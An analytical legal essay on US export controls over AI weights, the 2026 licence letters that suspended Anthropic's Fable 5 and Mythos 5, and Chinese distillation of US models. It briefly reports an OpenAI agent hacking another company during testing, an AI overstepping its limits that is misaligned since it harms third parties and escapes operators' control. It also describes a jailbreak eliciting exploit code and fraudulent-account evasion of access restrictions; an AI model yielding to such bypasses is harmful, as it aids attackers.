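BIS left open weights out of the January 2025 control on policy grounds, not constitutional ones. It said that their benefits outweighed the risks "for now", because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The benefits it cited were that small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on open models, and governments could test the models for themselves. BIS added that the government would keep monitoring the risks and might act if they grew.

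### Whether open models would have emptied the control

A control on closed weights stops covering a particular model once open models catch up with it. If open developers trail closed ones by $L$ months and catch up by training larger models, a closed model drops out of the control roughly $L$ months after its release. The control as a whole would remain in effect, however, because each new frontier model enters it as an older one leaves.

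How much this matters depends on the lag, $L$. The January 2025 rule suggests the timescale BIS had in mind, because its chip limits treated "approximately 12 months" as one generation of models. A twelve-month lag would keep each model from foreign rivals for about a generation, but with a three-month lag the control would expire before a rival had much time to use the weights. A company could also wait and export without a licence, so a short lag would reduce the presumption of denial to a brief delay.

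BIS intended the lapse. It argued that nobody has a reason to divert a model when a better one is available for free, and that controlling the worse one only burdens its developer. This argument is good for models that differ only in general ability, but weaker for specialised ones. A closed model could be mediocre on average and exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, and an aggregate of benchmarks would hide that. Widely used benchmarks also tend to become too easy, so two models can both score near the maximum even if one is much better at harder work. $F$ could therefore rise too early.

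The control could also have failed to lapse when it should have. Suppose open developers catch up through better methods rather than larger training runs, and one of them publishes a model that matches the frontier after only $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. $F$ is then at most $5 \times 10^{25}$, so the threshold stays at $10^{26}$ and BIS still requires licences for closed weights above it, even those no better than the public ones. The objection therefore depends on an assumption about how open models catch up, and BIS's test would have worked as intended only if they did so with more compute.

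Foreign developers could also have changed what the United States controlled. If a Chinese company had published a sufficiently large and capable model, it could have freed American closed models from the licence requirement without any action by BIS. That follows from BIS's reasoning, since the published model would already have been available to everyone, but it means the control could have shrunk quickly and at a time BIS did not choose.

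### Non-enforcement and removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and BIS published it two days later. Compliance was due on 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

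The press release did not repeal the rule. Commerce issued it in two versions, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. It later explained that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. These details come from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

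In June 2025 an industry official complained that the AI rules had become "incredibly unclear", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Officials had told some companies they could still use the licence exceptions in a rule that BIS had said it would rescind.

On 12 May 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because Commerce had suspended the licence requirements for everyone and had not presented this as a draft or asked for comments. GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final and confirmed that the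 AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

This was uncomfortable for any company that had sent controlled weights abroad in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. It noted that the government has five years to bring a case, although a company could argue that it had relied on the press release. Prosecution always seemed unlikely, but a careful lawyer could not have assured a client that the licence requirement no longer applied.

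BIS removed the control on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that deals mainly with remote access to advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091, the foreign-product rule in § 734.9(l) and licence exception AIA among the deleted provisions. BIS kept some parts of the 2025 rule, including the worldwide reach of the foreign-product rule for chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The United States therefore still claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips, but no longer uses § 734.9(l) to claim it over the weights that foreign companies train on them.

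### The arguments over the rescission

GAO reports that the administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said withdrawing it would keep the United States at the forefront of AI. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also described it as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler. Mondaq reports another complaint, that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations. That complaint is understandable, since the rule sorted the world into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier of everyone else.

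Most of this criticism applies more to the chip quotas than to the control on weights. The charge of complexity applies to both, as the calculations with $F$ suggest. The harm to innovation is harder to judge. A closed developer mostly sells access to its model over a network, and BIS imposed no new restrictions on that. But BIS also expected American developers to need copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers well, and those copies would have required either a licence or storage that met its security guidelines. The control would therefore have placed some burden on companies, mainly those that wanted to host models in many countries or transfer them to foreign partners.

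The rule had defenders in the industry. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic "strongly supports" the framework and asks the administration to preserve and strengthen it. Its opening argument is about competition with China and chip smuggling. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, later criticised the decision not to enforce the rule because it partially suspended the controls on chip sales to Chinese firms. Neither argument addresses weights in much detail. In *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), WilmerHale thought that the administration still shared the rule's aim of keeping critical AI technology from adversaries.

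The best defence of the weights control is probably BIS's original one. A country can stop selling chips to a buyer who misuses them, but it can't get back a file, so it makes sense to check the recipient and the storage before the first copy leaves. The best reply is that developers already have strong reasons to do this, and BIS observed that they held their most advanced weights closely. A licence requirement adds little where a company would never have sent the file, and thieves would ignore it.

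This reply goes too far, because a developer protects its weights to the extent that a leak would hurt the company, and a leak could hurt the public far more. The storage condition would have addressed this difference, at least for copies abroad. It seems to be the part of the control most worth reviving, and a government could impose it without a presumption of denial for most of the world.

### What an unenforced control leaves unknown

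In the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS announced its non-enforcement policy before anyone had to comply, so there is no enforcement record that could settle the arguments about the entry.

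No one can say how firmly BIS would have applied the presumption of denial. It might have refused almost everyone, or approved any reputable foreign bank that agreed to store the weights securely. BIS forecast only that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add about 800 submissions, and it did not say how many would concern weights.

Nobody had to calculate $F$ for a real licensing decision either. An official figure for even one model would have shown whether the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could convert benchmark scores into operations, and whether developers would accept the result. No foreign developer had to choose between applying for a US licence and ignoring § 734.9(l), either.

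Companies never had to comply with the control, so neither a theft of controlled weights nor the lack of a publicly known diversion would show whether it was necessary or effective. The administration's claim that it would have held back American innovation is also untested. Finding out would have required comparing companies' foreign hosting before and after the compliance date.

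## Using a model without receiving its weights

The 2025 control covered copies of weights but not the sale of a model's answers. Suppose a customer in Lisbon types a question into the Californian company's model, which runs on chips in California. The question and answer cross the border, but the weights stay in California. Whether the company has exported anything depends on whether the law applies to the answer she receives, the model that produced it, or the service as a whole.

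### BIS's advice on cloud services

BIS addressed an older version of this question in three advisory opinions, its written replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In a Mondaq article, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that BIS took the same position in all three, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014: giving someone remote use of cloud software is neither an export nor a deemed export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies widely relied on them.

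The position fits the definition of an export as a shipment or transmission, because the program stays on the provider's server. By this reasoning, the Californian company can answer the customer in Lisbon without exporting its model.

The opinions protect an AI company less than they seem to. They are only advisory, and BIS can depart from them, as it did for rented chips in November 2026. They are also based on the assumption that the provider sends no technology, which is harder to guarantee for a language model than for accounting software. An accounting program returns figures calculated from the customer's own data, whereas a language model can write a new program or explain an industrial process, and that answer could itself be controlled software or technology.

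### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter, a notice that a named company needs a licence for specified transactions. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

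Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and Business Standard carried Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restriction was necessary. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

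Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about ten that evening, Fable's users had lost access. Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A second letter, on 26 June, restored access for some users. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 institutions, all American. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The restrictions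 on Fable 5 stayed in place.

On 30 June a third letter lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said the decision was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

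### What the parties said about the cause

Accounts of the cause come from the two sides and from reporters' unnamed sources. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

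The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at one o'clock giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the export control was a reluctant last resort.

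Anthropic describes a much smaller incident, in which Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

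If these tests are right, this jailbreak gave an attacker little help. The next one might give more, which is presumably what worried officials, since Anthropic itself had presented the model as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards a government could apply: whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic argued from the first standard. There is a serious argument for the second, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, but that argument is stronger for weights than for access because a provider can close an account.

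Semafor reported a different cause, saying officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer writes that an account of access by a China-linked group comes from a single source, and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter with it.

### Whether the model is an item BIS can control

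The letter cites two legal powers but doesn't explain how they apply to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Those powers cover the customer in Lisbon only if the model is something BIS can control, answering her counts as exporting or releasing it, and the powers extend to users in every country.

Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, each model would have to be information needed for some other item, and the letter doesn't name one. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996, so the drafters were presumably not thinking of language models.

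Commerce has a fairly good argument that a model is an item it can control. One of the powers it cited, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not the control list describes it. A running model consists of weights and program code, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. Carrying a copy of Fable 5 to Lisbon would surely be an export.

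ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, would not have covered people who receive only a model's answers, even if BIS had been enforcing it.

A separate objection is that published software falls outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was widely available. The argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that using a model doesn't release it. If the customer in Lisbon never receives the model, opening the service to millions of people like her does not publish it either. Commerce has the opposite difficulty, because if every user receives the model, a service open to almost everyone begins to look like publication, although the terms of use might count as a restriction on passing it on. The objection has little force for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

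### Whether an answer releases the model

The sentence that Bloomberg quoted from the first letter concerns the export and transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" and doesn't mention access. A company that trusted the advisory opinions could have argued that it was free to keep serving foreign users because it wasn't sending them the models, but it would have risked a criminal penalty if it was wrong. The second letter suggests that Commerce did mean to restrict access, because Lutnick described the exemption from the licence requirement as permission for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

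The premise may well hold for Anthropic's own engineers. A foreign employee who can copy the weights can receive the model in the ordinary sense, so the *Harvard Law Review* essay excludes such employees from its objection, which concerns users. Under BIS's 2016 rule, access counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, and a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls treating an exchange of prompt and answer as a release "a considerable stretch".

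Commerce could reply that a user who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, and so obtain much of what the weights would have given her. The essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, which BIS exempts from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work back from it to the source code. The analogy is good but not decisive, because BIS exempted object code through an explicit rule and no such rule exists for a model's answers.

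The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. It is some evidence, but legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and one chamber's views in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising route, which is to treat the model's answer as the export. If the customer in Lisbon asks how to break into a particular system and the model provides a method, the answer might be information needed to use controlled intrusion software. That answer has plainly left the United States, and the government doesn't have to claim that she received the model.

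But this would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers. A translated poem, for example, is not technology on any reading. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Whether the letter was lawful would then depend on how well the filters worked, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter named models but no particular outputs, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most "potential access".

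Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for acting anyway. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that there was a deemed export to stop.

### Whether the cited powers reach every foreign person

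Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to foreign persons of every nationality and did not identify the military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

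The government's defence would depend on the word "diverted". Someone in Portugal can open an account for a user in Moscow, and an online service has fewer ways to detect such diversion than a chip distributor does. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so any remaining risk would have come through other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

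But almost anything can be diverted through a third country, so this defence would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for any item that military intelligence might want. It also doesn't explain why Americans are exempt, since they can lend out their accounts as easily as anyone else.

The other power, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, seems better suited to a worldwide rule because, as Mayer Brown describes it, it is not tied to particular countries. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had first completed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the statute required. Commerce could answer that interim controls are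 meant for emergencies, when there is no time to finish that process. Even if Commerce is right, the provision does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

Legal commentators were more divided over the letter than these objections suggest. Rozenshtein found its authority "plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Brian Egan, a former government lawyer, wrote that is-informed letters were not new but that this one's breadth was unprecedented. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, because courts give it considerable leeway on national security.

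The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers Treasury sanctions an even weaker option, although those on Russia already cover some cloud services. The statute behind the Russia sanctions bars restrictions on "informational materials", which a model's answers arguably are, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit and the next models

Anthropic complied and did not sue over the letter. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard.

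One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It said its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could not win back.

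Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's claim that no export classification covered access to models in the cloud. That claim is probably right, but it is not enough to win, because § 744.22(b) does not require a classification. The stronger argument was that access is not an export.

Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls, so no court ruled on the government's reading of the law. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported the withdrawal on 7 July. The government kept its reading, and Lutnick had reserved the right to use it again.

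On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The executive order of 2 June had described pre-release review as voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary that review could be after Anthropic gave the government an early look and still became subject to an export control.

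The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to comparable models from other companies. Officials replied, in effect, that they saw no other model at Mythos's level.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no entry yet. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule instead addresses the renting of computing power. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill outside export control, the AI Kill Switch Act, after an OpenAI agent had hacked another company during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

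### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in less than five hours from a user base that it put at hundreds of millions of people. A provider also sees what its customers ask. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A government that wants to stop a particular use can therefore control a served model much more easily than a file of weights.

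The letter instead asked for people to be blocked according to their legal status. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but an American on holiday in Lisbon could lawfully use the model, while a Portuguese student in Boston could not unless she had a green card. A passport would not always settle the matter either, because hers would not show whether she had one.

Given time, an AI company could collect documents and verify its customers' identities before opening accounts, as banks do. But the order took effect immediately, and even a good check makes mistakes when it covers millions of people. If 50 million foreign users tried to get in and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, the company would have served 50,000 people without a licence, under rules that set penalties per violation. Shutting everyone out may have been the only response a cautious lawyer could recommend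 that evening.

Users are harder to screen when the customer is a business. The AI company may know only that a request came from the firm's account, and the firm may have built the model into a product with its own users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Kara Bombach of the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that screening would have to cover automated requests, embedded tools and AI agents as well as people who log in. An agent has no nationality, so someone would have to trace each of its requests to a person.

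The exemption of 26 June avoided most of this. Commerce cleared listed organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to check which company held an account rather than each user's citizenship, and it could do that from its own records. Everyone off the list still could not use Mythos 5, whatever their nationality, and individual customers had no employer through whom to qualify.

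## Model outputs and distillation

Even if a provider keeps its model's weights on its own servers, the model's answers may contain information that export law controls. A rival can also collect millions of harmless answers and train its own model on them.

### When an answer is controlled information

Suppose the US control list covers a type of industrial bearing, and a company needs a licence to send the method for making it to a particular country. A customer in that country asks a Californian AI company's model how to make the bearing, and the model gives her a workable method. An American manufacturer would need a licence to email her the same text. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the AI company also needs a licence, because both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it is for, whether a person or a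 machine wrote it.

With help from an expert who used to classify items under the ITAR, the Law Reform Institute tested whether models can produce export-controlled information. It asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons-related items. But nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show how often they were right, which matters because a method that doesn't work is of little use to an adversary.

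Export licensing is designed for transfers of a known item from a known sender to a known recipient. A model, however, generates new text for each user, who may be anonymous. It does this in seconds, while an expert may need hours to classify a technical document. Whether a license is required also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a provider can rarely verify.

The company could try to classify every answer as the model writes it, but no current system does this reliably. It could block whole technical fields, but the controls span aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields. It would therefore turn away many students and engineers, while foreign models would still answer them. Or it could accept the legal risk. Just Security recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and more tolerance elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models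 already provide. That seems sensible, but companies can't rely on it until BIS and the State Department issue guidance.

The problem is easier to manage inside a laboratory. Foreign employees may use models that don't yet have their final safeguards, and giving one of these employees an answer that contains controlled technology could be a deemed export. But the company knows who its employees are and can log what they ask, as universities and defence contractors already do under technology control plans.

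### Who exports the answer

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of items out of the country. The foreign customer only receives the answer, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model, runs it and gives the customer access. Civil liability is strict, so the company may be liable even if the customer used a jailbreak. This is somewhat at odds with BIS's view that a laboratory doesn't export technology that a hacker steals from it. A jailbreak resembles theft because the user tricks the company's system, but it differs in that the system itself sends the answer.

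If a cloud provider hosts another company's model, both companies have some control. The developer trained the model and its safeguards, while the host runs the chips and may decide who gets an account. The host could cite BIS's older advice on rented computing power, though BIS did not write it to address model outputs. A user can also become an exporter, for instance by getting a method from the model while in California and emailing it to Singapore.

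### Whether the answer was already public

AI companies can reply that their models learn largely from public text, and that published information is exempt. This is right when a model repeats a method from an open textbook. But suppose five public papers each describe one step in making the bearing, and the model puts the steps in order and works out a missing sixth. The sixth step has not been published, but lawyers could argue either side of whether the arrangement of the other five is new information.

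A model's answer doesn't become published merely because the service that produced it is open to the public, since the answer went to one customer. The ITAR's exclusion for published information is also narrower than the EAR's and depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. The exclusion for published information probably covers a great many answers, but a provider can't tell which without checking each against the literature.

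### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Developers often use the technique legitimately, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In a simple form, the student's developer takes a prompt $x$ and the teacher's answer $y$, and measures how unlikely the student finds that answer:

$$L = -\log p_w(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with weights $w$, assigns to the teacher's answer. If the answer is a single word, the loss is about 0.69 when the student assigns it a probability of 50 percent and about 0.11 at 90 percent. Training lowers this loss, and after enough examples the student answers similar prompts much as the teacher would.

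The student gains skill at the kinds of task the prompts covered, at a fraction of what the teacher's developer spent. It doesn't gain the teacher's weights, architecture or training data, or abilities that the answers never displayed. It may not gain the teacher's safeguards either. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them.

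Distillation also doesn't replace most of the computing needed to train a model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, from post-training, which refines how it does particular tasks. He thinks measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models.

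The student's weights have different values from the teacher's and may also differ in number. They come from a separate training run, which often starts from a base model that the student's developer trained itself. An auditor who searched the developer's servers would find no copy of the teacher. Comparing the two models' files would not suggest that the student was distilled from the teacher, though other tests might.

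### What the laboratories have reported

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, then at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

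Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic also accused Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic was accusing at least seven laboratories by September.

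| Anthropic's account | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
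| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic put the total in September at nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

These numbers are small compared with the amount of data used in pretraining. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 200 million exchanges would total 200 billion tokens. Developers now commonly pretrain large models on more than ten trillion tokens, so the exchanges would add about 2 percent at most. That fits Chan's view that distillation mainly helps with post-training, where a modest amount of good data can matter a lot.

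### Replies and outside evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied US accusations of this kind, and in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain China's AI industry, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

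Anthropic's figures come from its own logs. The company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its work and has long argued for tighter export controls, though neither makes the figures wrong. It says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But logs are much better evidence that someone queried Claude than of what they did with the answers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's replies, so some of the traffic may have been used to serve customers, whether or not it was also used to train a model. It is even harder to establish from outside how much any of the traffic improved the Chinese models.

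On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. An official finding is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, although the agencies may have relied partly on US developers' logs. The claim seems too strong if "core" means most of the training, given the volumes Anthropic reports.

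The Business Times reports that in November a person familiar with the plans of Zhipu, one of the accused companies, said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model. Those safeguards could hardly have slowed Zhipu if it made no use of other companies' outputs. The claim comes from one unnamed source, but the source had no obvious reason to make it up.

### Bills, guidance and sanctions

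The US government has been quicker to accuse Chinese companies of distillation than to punish them for it. The White House accused them in April 2026, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. That month Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft that would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider putting them on the Entity List or under emergency economic sanctions. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass it.

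Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that a bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, develop guidance on countering distillation. The Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models and "derivative models", including those distilled from them. Neither bill had become law when they were reported that month.

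By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). BIS added seven companies in late November, but for the risk that they would divert advanced chips rather than for distillation (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the administration reportedly came close to blacklisting DeepSeek for supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

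Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 over its role in military modernisation. If Anthropic's account is right, Zhipu was distilling Claude a year and a half later, so a listing doesn't stop a company from collecting outputs. The providers' own defences may have done more to prevent it. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of reasoning text that others could extract, but had also lost it some revenue and inconvenienced legitimate customers.

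### Which law fits

Export law is poorly suited to distillation. Most of the answers in a distillation training set are ordinary code, summaries or arithmetic, which a provider can send to most customers abroad without a licence. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in Fortune that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Export law also puts the main duty on the sender, which in distillation is the victim. For example, if Claude writes a program for someone who turns out to work for Zhipu, Anthropic may have sent software to a company on the Entity List without a licence.

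Contract law covers distillation more directly. The leading US developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model, so a customer that does this breaches its agreement whether or not any single output is sensitive. But suing a company in China is slow and may recover nothing. The terms are also hard to enforce against people who never agreed to them, and Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with US models.

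Computer-misuse law fits the cases with fraudulent accounts. Just Security suggests it may be a more direct route than trade-secret law, since courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Computer-misuse law would fit less well if a customer opened an account honestly and later trained a model on the answers. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring a defendant from China to court.

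Contract law therefore seems the best fit for distillation in general, and computer-misuse law for the large campaigns Anthropic describes. Export law is still useful as a threat, because BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct threatens national security or foreign policy, even if no controlled technology left the United States. Listing can cut the company off from chips it wants. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions only if the conduct continues, partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

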